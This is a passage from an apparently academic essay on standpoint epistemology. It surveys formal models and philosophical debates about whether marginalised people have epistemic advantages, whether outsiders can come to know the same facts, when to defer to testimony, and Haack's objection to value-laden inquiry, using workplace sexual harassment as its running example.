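Marginal agents in the basic model have more evidence than dominant ones. To test whether this explains their whole advantage, Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, which reprints the article, has agents connect mostly with their own group. In a population of 18 with six marginal agents, if the chance of a connection is 80% within a group and 40% between groups, agents in both groups learn from about ten agents on average, including themselves. The marginal group still reaches the truth more often, though usually more slowly. When the dominant group has given up on B,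 the marginal group takes two to five times as long to reach the truth as in runs where everyone succeeds.

The advantage also depends on how completely the dominant group ignores the marginal group. In another version of the model, dominant agents discount marginal agents' results instead of ignoring them. Suppose a dominant agent is 50% confident that B is better and hears that a marginal agent tried B once and succeeded. If he fully trusted her, his confidence would rise to 60%. At the heaviest discount Wu tried, it rises to 52%. Even that small change is enough to stop the groups from settling on different answers. They then reach the truth equally often, though the marginal group gets there faster. If the dominant group fully trusts the marginal group's results, the difference in speed disappears too.

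This advantage is contingent, since the dominant agents could remove it by paying attention to the marginal group's evidence. It also has little to do with what marginal people experience. It arises because evidence flows only one way, which can result from contempt for a group or from a confidentiality agreement. Wu points out that the same model describes company scientists who read university research but keep their own results secret, and who gain the same advantage. She found it again in two further models, including one in which agents search for the highest point in a landscape with many peaks.

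If the dominant group sees the marginal group's evidence but not the reverse, the marginal group is at a disadvantage. In a commentary on Wu, Zollman points out that people shut out of education may never see the dominant group's evidence, in which case Wu's argument doesn't apply to them. The workers in the Mexican export factory who don't know why the company came, or whether it is about to leave, are in this position.

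Wu's model fits the early history of sexual harassment in one respect. The women in Ithaca had heard all their lives what men thought about bosses and secretaries, while few personnel directors had heard what the secretaries thought. But Wu's marginal agents also tell each other everything, and the women on Lin Farley's staff had never told anyone about their experiences. Before 1974 many of them were less like the marginal group in the model than like separate people, each with one result. The speak-out created the connections that Wu assumes. Once these exist, nobody in her model has to struggle for a standpoint, which fits Bright's proposal to drop the achievement thesis.

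Zollman calls the model a "proof-of-possibility". Ten thousand simulated runs can't show how often real groups gain anything from being ignored, because they include no observations of actual offices. Wu says that, under certain assumptions, she has found a sufficient condition for the advantage, not a necessary one.

### Turning down free evidence

Wu doesn't explain why dominant agents would ignore useful evidence. Prejudice is one obvious reason, but Kinney and Bright (2021), in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, looked for one that doesn't require ill will or bad reasoning. They cite a 2016 Pew poll in which 88% of Black Americans but only 50% of white Americans believed that the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. There was plenty of public evidence on the subject, which raises the question of why so many people had not taken it in.

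The question is harder than it looks because of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. It says that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Let *x* stand for the possible results of looking at the evidence. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each *x* and so expects

the sum over *x* of *P*(*x*) × the highest value any action has, given *x*.

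Someone who doesn't look at free evidence has to choose one action for all the cases. Someone who does look could do that too, by ignoring what she learned, so she can't be worse off. People who are trying to maximise expected value are being irrational if they turn down free evidence about their own privileges.

In Kinney and Bright's example, John, a white man, needs to take a train. A ticket costs $50. He could borrow his roommate's pass, but if an inspector looks at it closely, he will have to pay $250. He thinks there is a 20% chance that inspectors go easy on white passengers, in which case the risk of a close look is 10%. Otherwise it is 50%. His overall risk is 42%, so borrowing the pass would cost him $105 on average, and he buys a ticket.

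Suppose John can find out for free whether the inspectors are biased. If they are, borrowing the pass costs only $25 on average, so he will borrow it. If they aren't, he will buy a ticket as before. His expected cost falls to 0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50 = $45, so the information is worth $5 to him, as Good's theorem would lead us to expect.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory on which rational people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, they start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *R* of the probability of doing at least that well:

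value = *v*₁ + *R*(probability of at least *v*₂) × (*v*₂ − *v*₁) + *R*(probability of at least *v*₃) × (*v*₃ − *v*₂) + …

If *R* leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. For a cautious person, *R* might square them, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%.

If John is cautious in this way and finds out about the inspectors, his worst outcome is to learn that they are biased, borrow the pass and get caught anyway. The chance of that is 2%. He has a 98% chance of losing no more than $50, and an 18% chance of travelling free. So for him the value of finding out is

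−250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −56.30.

If he doesn't find out, he buys a ticket and loses $50. Kinney and Bright conclude that John would pay up to $6.30 to stay ignorant, because he would be tempted to take a risk if he had the information. Since he is cautious, he gives the 2% chance of disaster almost double weight and the 18% chance of a free journey very little.

On Buchak's theory, John wouldn't want to buy a ticket once he found out that the inspectors were biased. He would then value borrowing the pass at −$47.50, slightly better than −$50 for buying a ticket. He avoids finding out because he now disagrees with the choice he would make afterward. If he could commit himself to buying a ticket, the information would do him no harm. Kinney and Bright acknowledge that Johanna Thoma has raised a serious objection to applying Buchak's theory generally to sequences of decisions, and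 they use the theory as a proof of concept rather than as the true theory of rational choice.

The result also depends on how likely people think they are to face the choice. In Yong's *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance* (2024), John has to decide whether to step in when one passenger shouts racial slurs at another, and the numbers are the same. He avoids the information if he is certain to face this choice, but wants it if he thinks there is only a 50% chance that he ever will. His preference switches at about 61%. Yong therefore suggests teaching people about their privileges early, before they can see what the knowledge might lead them to do.

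Yong also notes that a slightly cautious John, who raises probabilities to the power 1.1 instead of squaring them, would accept the information. With Kinney and Bright's numbers, he starts to avoid it at a power of about 1.3. Yong concludes that more cautious people will avoid information in more cases, but this is true only up to a power of about 2.1. Above that, John would buy a ticket even if he knew that the inspectors favoured him, so the information would not tempt him to go without one and he has no reason to avoid it.

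The model is better at explaining why John doesn't know than why anyone else does. Kinney and Bright contrast him with Kelly, a person of colour who would be checked so often that Kelly would buy a ticket whether or not the inspectors favour white people. Kelly has no reason to avoid learning about the bias, but the information has no value for this decision because it wouldn't change what Kelly does. Kelly may still learn about the bias by accident or from friends, but then the explanation is again experience and contacts.

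Kinney and Bright say that their explanation is only a possible one. To show that it is correct, researchers would have to find that people turn down free information because it might tempt them to take risks. They would also have to find that members of privileged groups overestimate their own chances of getting into trouble. Suppose John already knew that he would probably get away with borrowing the pass and wrongly thought that everybody else would too. Learning about the bias would change his opinion of other people's risks but not of his own, so he would have no reason to avoid that information.

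Similarly, the second observer of MacKinnon's supervisor might not want to know whether the company listens to men who complain on a woman's behalf. If he learned that it usually does, he might feel that he should speak up, at a small risk of losing his job. A more ordinary explanation is that he doesn't look closely because he would feel guilty if he saw harassment and did nothing. Kinney and Bright accept that guilt and discomfort explain many cases, but they argue that even if a company trained its staff to put up with the discomfort, some of them might still prefer not to know.

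### Reading the same evidence differently

John needs to learn only one fact about ticket inspectors. The two observers in the office have the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. Saint-Croix (2018) tries to represent this difference in the dissertation *Non-Ideal Epistemology in a Social World*, a chapter of which became an article in 2020.

Saint-Croix's central notion is an evidential support relation, which connects a piece of evidence with what it supports. A mechanic, for example, takes a certain noise to mean that a belt needs replacing. A Muslim woman in the United States may learn that a certain look indicates prejudice. People can also accept connections that don't hold, like the man who thinks the flat bottoms of clouds are evidence that the earth is flat. Experts on a subject accept more of these connections than most people around them, and the connections they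 accept are more accurate.

Saint-Croix rejects some simpler accounts of what a standpoint provides. If it provided only knowledge of what it is like to be a woman, nobody could pass that knowledge on to a man. If it included whatever women can convey by comparing their experiences with familiar ones, every woman would have a standpoint automatically, including those who had never thought about why men treat them as they do. The view that a standpoint provides expert *knowledge* avoids these problems but requires too much, because someone can judge hostile looks better than most people without meeting all the conditions philosophers set for knowledge.

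The formal part adapts a logic by Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit that represents each piece of evidence as the set of possible situations that fit it. Suppose there are just two possible situations: the woman in the office welcomes the supervisor's attention, or she doesn't. She laughs at his jokes, and she takes the stairs whenever he is waiting for the lift. The second observer thinks the laughter fits only "welcome" and the stairs fit either. The first observer, who knows why people laugh at their boss's jokes, thinks the laughter fits either and the stairs fit only "unwelcome". Each believes whatever fits all the evidence, and they reach opposite conclusions without any mistake in logic.

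The logic also allows evidence to conflict. If a colleague the second observer trusts tells him that the attention is unwelcome, no possibility fits all his evidence. He can keep both pieces of evidence and suspend judgment until he works out which one is misleading.

Saint-Croix's model describes the disagreement clearly, but it doesn't show how an advantage arises. It defines experts as people whose connections are closer to the real ones, so experts are better placed by definition. Whether living in a certain position makes people experts is a separate question, and Saint-Croix treats standpoint theorists' claims about it as hypotheses. The same logic could describe the store detective who takes a Black teenager's glance to fit only "planning to steal", and his conclusion would follow just as well.

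The account is more useful for deciding how to involve people in research. Saint-Croix considers the suggestion that researchers could simply "harvest" what women know, by consulting them whenever it seems relevant and otherwise carrying on without them. The trouble is that people without the expertise often can't tell when they need it. A driver who doesn't know what soft brakes mean has no reason to visit a mechanic. Similarly, Kate Harps's personnel director couldn't have known to ask an expert about complaints over typing, because he saw no connection between typing and sex. Someone who could see it would have had to be in the room already. (The abstract in the Diversity Reading List describes the 2020 article as a "minimal version of standpoint epistemology", and this argument doesn't need a stronger one.)

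### Better knowers or better groups

One could argue for including a member of a marginal group in an inquiry on the grounds that she is a better inquirer than the others, or merely that she is different from them. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong 2024) treats these as two causal theories that people often confuse.

According to the diversity theory, which owes much to Longino, mixed groups do better because their members are less likely to share a bias or hidden assumption, and together have more information. The theory doesn't require any member to be better at inquiry than the others. According to the advantage theory, social subordination improves an individual's own capacity for inquiry, provided she has achieved a standpoint. A common explanation is that she has "double vision", like Blanche in Wylie's example, who knows her employers' view of the world as well as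 her own.

Jeong distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the advantage theory. On the strong version, people from subordinate backgrounds are better inquirers across a whole field, such as development studies, given equal money, training and contacts. That could justify giving them extra points in university hiring. On the weak version, their background helps them with some questions in the field. Jeong calls this version trivial, since a degree in statistics does the same. That seems too dismissive when the question is whether a secretary is being harassed, because an advantage in answering that question alone is worth knowing about.

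The two theories would make different predictions about three teams with equal funding and training: one of women who have worked as waitresses, one of men who have owned restaurants, and one mixed. If the strong advantage theory is right about restaurants, the team of waitresses should do best or tie with the mixed team. If diversity is what matters, the mixed team should beat both.

Jeong's distinction also helps to classify Wu's result. The cause is a kind of diversity, although the outcome looks like an advantage because one group ends up with better beliefs than the other. The marginal agents benefit because other people keep trying something that the marginal agents had given up on. They are no better at weighing evidence than the dominant agents, and one who moved to a university department where everyone shared results and listened to each other would do no better than her colleagues.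 Wu's model therefore does not support the strong version, but it does show how a group could come to know more without its members being better inquirers.

### When the groups disagree about success

Wu's agents all agree on whether B succeeded when one of them tries it, and Wu acknowledges that they share a single "reality". John and Kelly also agree that it is bad to lose $250. It is reasonable to assume such agreement for many questions about harassment. Waitresses and restaurant owners can agree on whether a woman lost her shifts after refusing the owner, even if only the waitresses were paying attention.

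Suppose a company tries a new complaints procedure in ten offices. In six of them, more women complain and fewer resign. In the other four, nothing changes. A group of secretaries counts the six offices as successes, because women there are reporting their bosses instead of leaving. A manager who thinks most complaints are a fuss about flirting counts the same six as failures and the other four as successes. Both start out 50% confident that the procedure is an improvement, and both use Wu's rule with a *p* of 60%. The secretaries become 69% confident that it is, and the manager's confidence falls to 31%. He has listened to everything they told him, but more results like these will move the two sides further apart.

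## Whether outsiders can come to know the same facts, 2019 to 2026

The dominant agents in Jingyi Wu's model could catch up with the marginal ones by listening to them. If *only* women could know that a supervisor is harassing his secretary, listening to them would not help a man know it. Standpoint theorists rarely put the claim so bluntly, but Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, finds several who hold that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint. Patricia Hill Collins, for example, wrote that the angle of vision Black women share is "unavailable to others". Most recent writers on the question reject this view, but two philosophers in Osnabrück defended a version of it in April 2026.

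### What Jane can't find out

Lidal Dror makes the main case against "only" in "Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?" (2023). His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Oppressed people tend to have more experience of how their oppression works, and more reason to want to understand it.
2. Other people can get the same evidence and motives if they make the effort.
3. What others can't get is the experience of living under that oppression, so an in-principle advantage would have to come from knowing what this is like.
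4. But claims about how oppression works are mostly about how some people treat others, for instance whether they restrict their freedom. Nobody's feelings make such claims true.
5. So knowing what oppression feels like doesn't generally give anyone better grounds for these claims.
6. The advantage is therefore contingent, except where the truth of a claim depends on the experience itself.

*Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner 2026) describes the example Dror uses to support step 5. In it, Jane is a white activist who knows practically everything about anti-Black racism in the United States that anyone can learn without being Black. Dror models her on Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows all the science of colour but has never seen red. Jackson thought Mary would learn something when she first saw it. Dror grants that Jane doesn't know how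 racism feels to a Black person, but denies that knowing the feeling would much improve her understanding of how racism works.

Much of this applies to Catharine MacKinnon's example of the supervisor. An outsider can find out who decides on the woman's pay, what the supervisor said to her, and what happened to the last woman who turned him down. But this is harder than Step 2 makes it sound. Quill Kukla has pointed out that people are more likely to hide bigotry when nobody it targets is around, and a supervisor may behave himself in front of other men. Dror suggests that outsiders volunteer with organisations that help vulnerable women, but that would teach a man more about harassers in general than about the one in his office. Still, these obstacles are practical, and a hidden camera would remove some of them.

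The exception in step 6 matters here because harassment has to be unwanted, and whether the woman wants the attention depends on her attitude. She normally knows this directly, while her colleagues, male or female, have to ask her or work it out. Her advantage therefore doesn't extend to women in general.

What Jane's case shows depends on which facts she knows. In the passage that Walter and Mossner quote, Dror says she knows all the descriptive facts. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) describes her as knowing all the normative facts too. If Jane already knows what is wrong with each practice, the example assumes that an outsider can know this. If she knows only the descriptive facts, she could be like the second observer, who knows what everyone earns and still sees a flirtation. For Dror's argument to work, Jane must also understand why the facts matter.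 She can gain that understanding without being Black, but not just by reading the statistics.

Dror also thinks that social scientists and historians are best placed to understand oppression, if they can do systematic research and their own experience of oppression hasn't misled them. This was false for sexual harassment in 1974, since there were no data and the women in Lin Farley's class knew more about it than any professor of sociology. Jane can learn about racism from books because other people, many of whom had suffered from it, discovered the facts those books contain.

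### What Toole thinks identity changes

Toole gives social identity a larger role in knowledge than Dror does. In a 2020 article, she argues against intellectualism, the view that whether a person knows something depends only on epistemic features such as their evidence and its reliability. If intellectualism is right, any two people with the same evidence for a claim either both know it or both don't.

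She starts with a pair of cases that Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley made famous. Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday, sees long queues and decides to come back on Saturday. She was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she knows it will be open. James has the same evidence, but he has a bill due and very little in his account. When his husband remarks that banks sometimes change their hours, James admits that he doesn't know the bank will be open. Many people feel that both are right. If so, Hannah knows and James doesn't because he has more to lose by being wrong, even though their evidence is the same.

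Toole proposes that social identity can also make such a difference, though not by raising the standard of proof as high stakes do. This qualification matters because the woman in the office could lose her job over a mistaken accusation. Under a theory based on stakes, she would therefore need more proof than a visitor with nothing to lose to know that the supervisor is harassing her.

Walter and Mossner retell a case of Toole's in which Black women living in a poor area accuse a white policeman of rape, and Moira and June both hear about it. Moira, who is Black, can imagine herself in the women's position and believes them. June, who is white, assumes they are lying. Toole says Moira can know that Black women might not report a rape for fear that nobody would believe them, but June cannot know this.

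An intellectualist can reply that Moira probably has more evidence, since she is likely to have heard all her life how the police treat Black women. Toole tries to rule this out by considering people who share the relevant background beliefs and ought to be equally confident. But then June already has good enough grounds and is failing to use them. Her identity may explain the failure, but it doesn't make the knowledge unavailable to her. June could also ask some Black women whether they would go to the police.

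Toole's later work is closer to this conclusion. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, she separates the advantages of a social location from those of a standpoint and borrows the term "epistemic peer" from the debate about disagreement. For example, two friends always split the restaurant bill in their heads, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. They are peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at handling it, so neither has an obvious reason to trust her own answer more. If one of them has had too much wine or hasn't looked at the bill, the other is better placed to get the answer right.

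Toole counts either more evidence or greater competence as an advantage, so two people can each have an advantage over the other. A waitress has more evidence about her boss than a labour economist does, but the economist may be better at judging whether a cut in shifts is suspicious or seasonal. We then have to ask which of them is more likely to be right overall. The friends in the restaurant can answer that from their track record, but nobody has recorded how often the two observers in MacKinnon's office were right about harassment. The second observer can sincerely consider himself the first observer's peer or superior, and see no reason to change his mind.

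Toole says outsiders can improve their understanding by joining in consciousness-raising and by getting evidence of oppression from testimony and observation, even if they never experience it themselves.

### An excuse for ignorance

Tilton calls the opposing view the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. She derives it from the premises that only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint, and that people without the standpoint face strong and substantive limits on what they can know. Together, these premises imply that privileged people cannot overcome their ignorance about things that matter.

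Tilton's main example is the philosopher Kate Manne. Manne's book *Down Girl* (2018) is about how misogyny keeps all women in their place, but the book concentrates on straight, white women. Manne explained that if she tried to go further from her own privileged position, she would "inevitably" make a mess of it. Tilton thinks such modesty benefits the person who shows it, because she gets credit for knowing her limits without having to do any work, while other people go on suffering from her ignorance. In Tilton's view, she also avoids blame, since she didn't choose her position and can't leave it.

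Walter and Mossner reasonably object that a thesis can have unwelcome consequences and still be true, and that people who can never understand everything can still have a duty to learn what they can. Dror also concedes that if a privileged person needs a great deal of time and work to catch up, this may partly excuse them, so a contingent disadvantage can provide an excuse too.

But Tilton has an argument that doesn't depend on the consequences. Susan Brownmiller published an influential book on rape in 1975, and Angela Davis criticised her for repeating the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner, another white feminist, had attacked the same myth in 1972, which suggests that being white didn't prevent Brownmiller from knowing better. Lerner also explained that the myth went with a second one, that Black women are promiscuous, which helped people excuse the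 exploitation of both Black men and Black women. She noted that Black women had seen this connection very clearly. Brownmiller could have learned it from them or from Lerner's book.

One case like Lerner's is enough to refute the claim that being white makes this knowledge impossible. It doesn't show how many white feminists would have gained it, and Tilton doesn't suggest that doing so is easy. She takes seriously what Mariana Ortega calls "loving, knowing ignorance", in which white feminists read and cite women of colour, wrongly think they now understand them, and spread their misunderstandings with added authority. Ortega's remedy is to spend a long time in other people's worlds, learning how they speak and how they see you, which few people have the time to do properly. Tilton answers that standpoints come in degrees. A man who has questioned some of his assumptions and talked to the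 women he works with will usually understand harassment better than a man who has done neither.

### Who decides what counts as achieved

If standpoints come in degrees, someone has to judge how fully a person has achieved one, and Tilton leaves open who that should be. Liam Kofi Bright is wary of the achievement thesis because he suspects that, in practice, people will count as having achieved a standpoint when they agree with academics in the humanities. A waitress who disagrees with a professor about harassment would then be judged not to have achieved the standpoint of waitresses. Bright would rather go by a majority vote of the waitresses.

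He supports this with the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities. If 101 women vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%, so voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters have. The women also wouldn't be voting independently if they had all grown up with the idea that a secretary should take her boss's advances as a compliment. Kai Milanovich made a similar objection in 2025, pointing out that marginalised people also believe propaganda and bad theories, and that a leader who merely represents their opinions can't challenge those beliefs.

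Milanovich also thinks that Bright leaves out the purpose of a standpoint. Milanovich borrows Toole's example of Elsabeth, a college student who uses a wheelchair. When the college asks about access, Elsabeth can list the doors without automatic buttons, which another student has never had to think about. Milanovich thinks this knowledge comes from Elsabeth's social location. She would begin to have a standpoint if she and others worked out why the college built its doors that way, who else has trouble with them and why nobody had asked about access before.

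A poll of wheelchair users would be the better way to find out what they want from the college, and someone who negotiates for them should know the result. But the poll may tell us much less about why the doors are the way they are. Milanovich answers the charge of elitism by saying that a standpoint is never finished and must fit the experience of the people it concerns. This answer helps only if the waitress can make the professor revise the theory. If he dismisses all her objections as signs that she hasn't yet achieved the standpoint, Bright is right about him.

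On both accounts, outsiders can come to know the same facts. Anyone can read the result of a poll, and Milanovich thinks an assistant who accompanied Elsabeth every day would run into many of the same barriers and gradually come to know the building as she does.

### Knowing with feeling

Walter and Mossner think Dror, Tilton and Toole have all underestimated the emotions. On a weak version of their claim, feelings lead people to knowledge that others could also reach by detached reasoning. For example, a woman may feel uneasy about a remark she believes ought to flatter her. Alison Jaggar called such feelings "outlaw emotions". The unease gives her a reason to ask what is wrong with the remark, and once she has worked it out, she can explain it to someone who never felt uneasy.

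Walter and Mossner defend the strong version, on which some knowledge of oppression consists partly of feeling, so people who haven't lived through the oppression can't fully have it. They draw on the philosopher Peter Goldie's example of a man who knows from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. Then he slips, hears the ice crack and thinks of the danger with fear. Goldie says that the man now thinks about the ice in a wholly new way, rather than having his old thought with a feeling added. Walter and Mossner compare this with the writer Julia Serano, who knew before her gender transition that men mistreat women, but felt that she fully understood it only when men began to treat her that way, with "enraged venom in their voices".

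Serano plausibly learned something important, but grasping a fact in a new way doesn't make it a fact that nobody else can know. In the passage that Walter and Mossner quote, Goldie says that the man on the lake is now thinking of "the very same dangers" as before. Someone who had drilled a hole and measured the ice would also have known that it might break, perhaps better than the man who fell.

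Walter and Mossner also argue that the same touch can be harassment or flirtation depending on how the target experiences it, and that European Union law defines harassment partly by whether the behaviour is intimidating, humiliating or offensive. They think Dror is therefore wrong to treat harassment as something we can analyse without mentioning feelings. This is a fair criticism of step 4, but the fact it relies on falls under the exception in step 6. It is a fact about one woman's mind, and her colleagues of either sex can learn it by asking her. Dror says that once the woman reports her feelings, they become evidence that everybody shares.

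Walter and Mossner's best argument is about new cases. They imagine a man who has never experienced harassment and who learns from women that groping, catcalling and standing too close are examples of it. He then sees a colleague look at a woman's chest a moment too long. He adds this to his checklist, and soon afterwards hears a man tell a woman to smile more often. However long his list gets, he can always meet a case that isn't on it. Walter and Mossner think that women who have lived with such behaviour recognise it as a whole, from a silence or a forced smile, as we recognise a face.

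John McDowell's argument about evaluative concepts also implies that a checklist isn't enough to recognise harassment, but it doesn't follow that one must have suffered it. A radiologist can recognise diseases on a scan without a checklist, including diseases she has never had. Connie Korbel's bartenders watched her boss and recognised what he was doing. In the surveys, women's and men's ratings overlapped by almost 90%, often for incidents they had never heard of, which would be hard to explain if most men had only a checklist.

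One of Walter and Mossner's own examples shows the limits of feeling. At a team lunch, a senior woman puts her hand on a junior colleague's arm and tells her that with lips like that she could get away with anything in the company. Nobody reacts. Walter and Mossner ask how their learner could possibly tell whether this is a compliment, a moment of friendship or an advance. But a woman who had often experienced harassment might not be able to tell either. She would want to know whether the two are friends and whether the senior woman decides on promotions, and the learner can ask the same questions. Walter and Mossner accept in a footnote that marginalised people may disagree about particular cases.

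They also argue that outsiders' need for testimony proves they are disadvantaged in principle. If mathematicians stopped talking to Jane, she could still work out the theorems herself, and she could learn about thin ice by stepping on it. But if Black people stopped telling her about racism, she could not find out about it on her own. However, we often know things that we could only have learned from other people. Historians know who won the Battle of Waterloo, though none of them saw it. The women in Ithaca also depended on one another, since none of them could have found out from her own case how common harassment was.

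So an in-principle advantage remains in knowing what harassment is like, as Dror had already granted. Vanello explains more exactly why this matters. After a man harasses a woman, she has to fit the experience into the story of her life and come to think of herself as someone to whom this has happened. That hurts, and Vanello argues that the pain is part of what makes harassment wrong, not just a reaction to it. If so, people who know exactly what it is like understand an aspect of the wrong in a way that others can't quite share. Others can still know that she has this pain and that it counts against the man who caused it. Vanello says he isn't claiming a general epistemic privilege for people who have suffered a wrong, and that others can learn the concept of sexual harassment and use it to identify cases.

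### What one person can tell another

Suppose the woman in the office tells a male colleague, "What you saw by the lift this morning was harassment." She knows this, he has good reason to trust her, and he believes her. He now knows that he witnessed harassment, although he noticed nothing odd at the time, so she is not the only one who could know this fact.

Michael Hannon used testimony to argue against the strong view in 2025. Walter and Mossner answer that the view is only that outsiders can't know *everything* marginalised people know. Their position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer use the fact that a supervisor is harassing someone as an example of what outsiders can't know.

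Testimony doesn't always give outsiders the knowledge they lack. On Brownmiller's account, which Vanello quotes, Carmita Wood was too ashamed to tell the claims investigator why she had quit, and said only that her reasons were personal. When the state did consider the harassment, it ruled that this was not a good reason to leave a job. Someone who hears and believes every detail may still need to learn to understand their significance.

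If a man takes a woman's word that something was harassment, he knows *that* it was harassment but may not understand *why*. Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* discusses an example in which a non-binary person tells someone that marking gender-neutral toilets with mermaids and aliens is harmful, even if the designer meant well. Suppose this is true and the listener believes it without asking for reasons. If a friend then asks her what is wrong with mermaids, she can only say that somebody told her they were harmful. She also probably won't notice when another sign, or a joke in a company newsletter, does the same kind of harm.

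The colleague in the office would understand why the woman laughs at her supervisor's jokes if he could explain that she knows the last woman who refused the supervisor lost her best shifts. To recognise the next case, he would have to notice such connections by himself, perhaps in an office where the boss never touches anyone and only complains about typing. Understanding and recognition don't always go together. A law student may be able to explain MacKinnon's theory and still miss harassment at the next desk, while a bartender who has never heard of the theory may notice that a waitress is being harassed and give her an excuse to leave by saying his car won't start.

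A man can learn from other people that something was harassment, why it was, and how to recognise new cases, but not equally fast. A single sentence may be enough for the first. To understand why, he usually needs a conversation in which he can ask questions. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that such conversations can produce "secondhand" moral knowledge, an alternative both to having the experience oneself and to simply accepting what someone says. *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (Larson, 2026) uses this idea to argue that people who support a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint, and that what they know can be identical in content to what members of the group know from experience. Recognising new cases also takes practice and correction, as it did for Wilfrid Sellars's necktie seller.

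Larson's claim goes too far if it includes knowing what the experience is like. Researchers could test whether it holds for recognising harassment. They could tell one group of men only which of fifty incidents were harassment, let a second group also read the women's explanations, and let a third discuss the incidents with the women for several weeks. All three groups would then judge fifty new incidents whose consequences for the women the researchers already knew. If the third group predicted those consequences no better than the first, that would support Walter and Mossner.

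### When to defer

Many people have concluded from standpoint epistemology that outsiders should defer to marginalised people, which means adopting a marginalised person's judgment and not investigating further. A freelance journalist named Helen offered Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò a story she was preparing because it concerned Blackness and she had "no idea what it is like to be Black". Táíwò is Black but also a professor of philosophy, and he objects that deference mostly benefits people who already have access to such opportunities, who tend to be the best-off members of their group. Helen's offer would have done nothing for those who never meet a journalist. He also thinks that deference separates people who could be working together to change things.

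It is often unclear whom to defer to. In 1981, Phyllis Schlafly said that virtuous women hardly ever had a problem with sexual harassment, while MacKinnon said that harassment was part of women's working lives. A man who wanted to defer to women would have had to use his own judgment to choose between them.

Tilton and Toole accept what they call practical deference. For example, most of us defer to climate scientists because we lack the time to check their work, although we could in principle learn to. Tilton and Toole reject deference based on the idea that outsiders could never find out for themselves. They think people who habitually defer become lazy and never learn to ask good questions. In their view, such people also make poor allies, because they can't defend their opinions to people who disagree and they leave all the work to those who are already overburdened.

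They recommend giving "special weight" to what marginalised people say about their marginalisation, and asking for their reasons when it is surprising. Bayes' rule shows how this differs from deference. Suppose the second observer is 10% confident that the supervisor is harassing the woman, and a colleague who used to work for the same man says that he is. If she would say this in 80% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones, her testimony multiplies the odds by eight and should raise the observer's confidence to 47%. A second, independent witness who is equally reliable should raise it to 88%. A witness who would say it in 80% of real cases but also 40% of innocent ones should raise it only from 10% to 18%. If the observer deferred, he would adopt each speaker's opinion regardless of these figures. In practice nobody knows the figures, so he has to estimate each speaker's reliability from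 what she has seen and how she reasons.

Sometimes he should defer anyway, at least for the moment. If the woman asks him not to leave her alone with the supervisor this afternoon, he should stay and ask for her reasons later, because she could be badly harmed if she is right and he leaves, while he loses little by staying if she is mistaken. Tilton and Toole's criticism applies to someone who never asks for the reasons.

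Deferring can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. Larson discusses an article by Holly Lawford-Smith and William Tuckwell, who compare an ally to a good friend. A friend who always defers can comfort you but can't tell you when you are making a mistake. If the woman is about to file a complaint with the wrong dates, a colleague who thinks it isn't his place to correct her won't help her avoid the error.

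Tuckwell also co-wrote the 2024 proposal on Cardiff University's blog with Shang Long Yeo, according to Charles Sturt University's *Media contributions*. The proposal is about whom to ask for evidence, rather than whom to obey. If all we know about two people is that one belongs to an oppressed group and the other to a dominant one, we should seek evidence about the oppression from the first, who is more likely to have relevant experience, motives and contacts. But group membership is only a rough sign of these things, so if we learn more about the individuals, we should go by that instead. For example, an investigator who knows nothing else about the staff should start by asking the women. If she learns that one of them joined last week, and that a man has sat opposite the supervisor for three years and has helped two women complain about him, she should talk to the man first.

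The blog's reply to a reader mentions wrongs that consist in treating one group worse than another, which a person may be unable to detect from her own experience alone. Sex discrimination is one example. Diane Williams knew what her supervisor had done to her, but to win her case she had to show that he had put an obstacle in front of women and not men. A woman in her position may not know how her boss behaves when he is alone with a male employee, so an investigator needs to ask the men as well.

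## Whether values in inquiry let wishes decide the facts, 1993 to 2026

Suppose an investigator has asked everyone in the office, men as well as women, and the second observer still thinks the supervisor is flirting. The first observer can say that the second lacks the sensitivity he would need to see the harassment. She may be right, but she could say the same about anyone who disagreed with her, and then nobody could show her that she was wrong.

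The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar complaint about the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Adler's theory could explain both men's actions by their feelings of inferiority, so neither case tested it. If agreeing with the first observer counts as proof that someone can see harassment, and disagreeing counts as proof that he can't, her claim is no easier to test than Adler's.

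Relying on values in inquiry also raises a worry about wishful thinking. People with strong values usually want certain things to be true. If they need those values to see the facts, it isn't obvious what stops them from seeing whatever suits their politics.

### Haack's objection

In 1993 the British philosopher Susan Haack published "Epistemological Reflections of an Old Feminist". As the title suggests, she did not object to feminism as a political movement, but she did object to an argument made by some defenders of feminist epistemology. They started from a familiar point in the philosophy of science, that the available evidence often does not settle which of two theories is true. They concluded that scientists have to choose on other grounds, and may as well choose the theory with the better political consequences.

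Haack replied that if the evidence doesn't settle a question, we should admit that we don't know. Sometimes we have to act anyway, and then our values can properly help us decide what to do. A manager with an inconclusive complaint against a supervisor might move him to another floor while she investigates, because the move does him little harm if he is innocent, but that gives her no reason to believe he is guilty.

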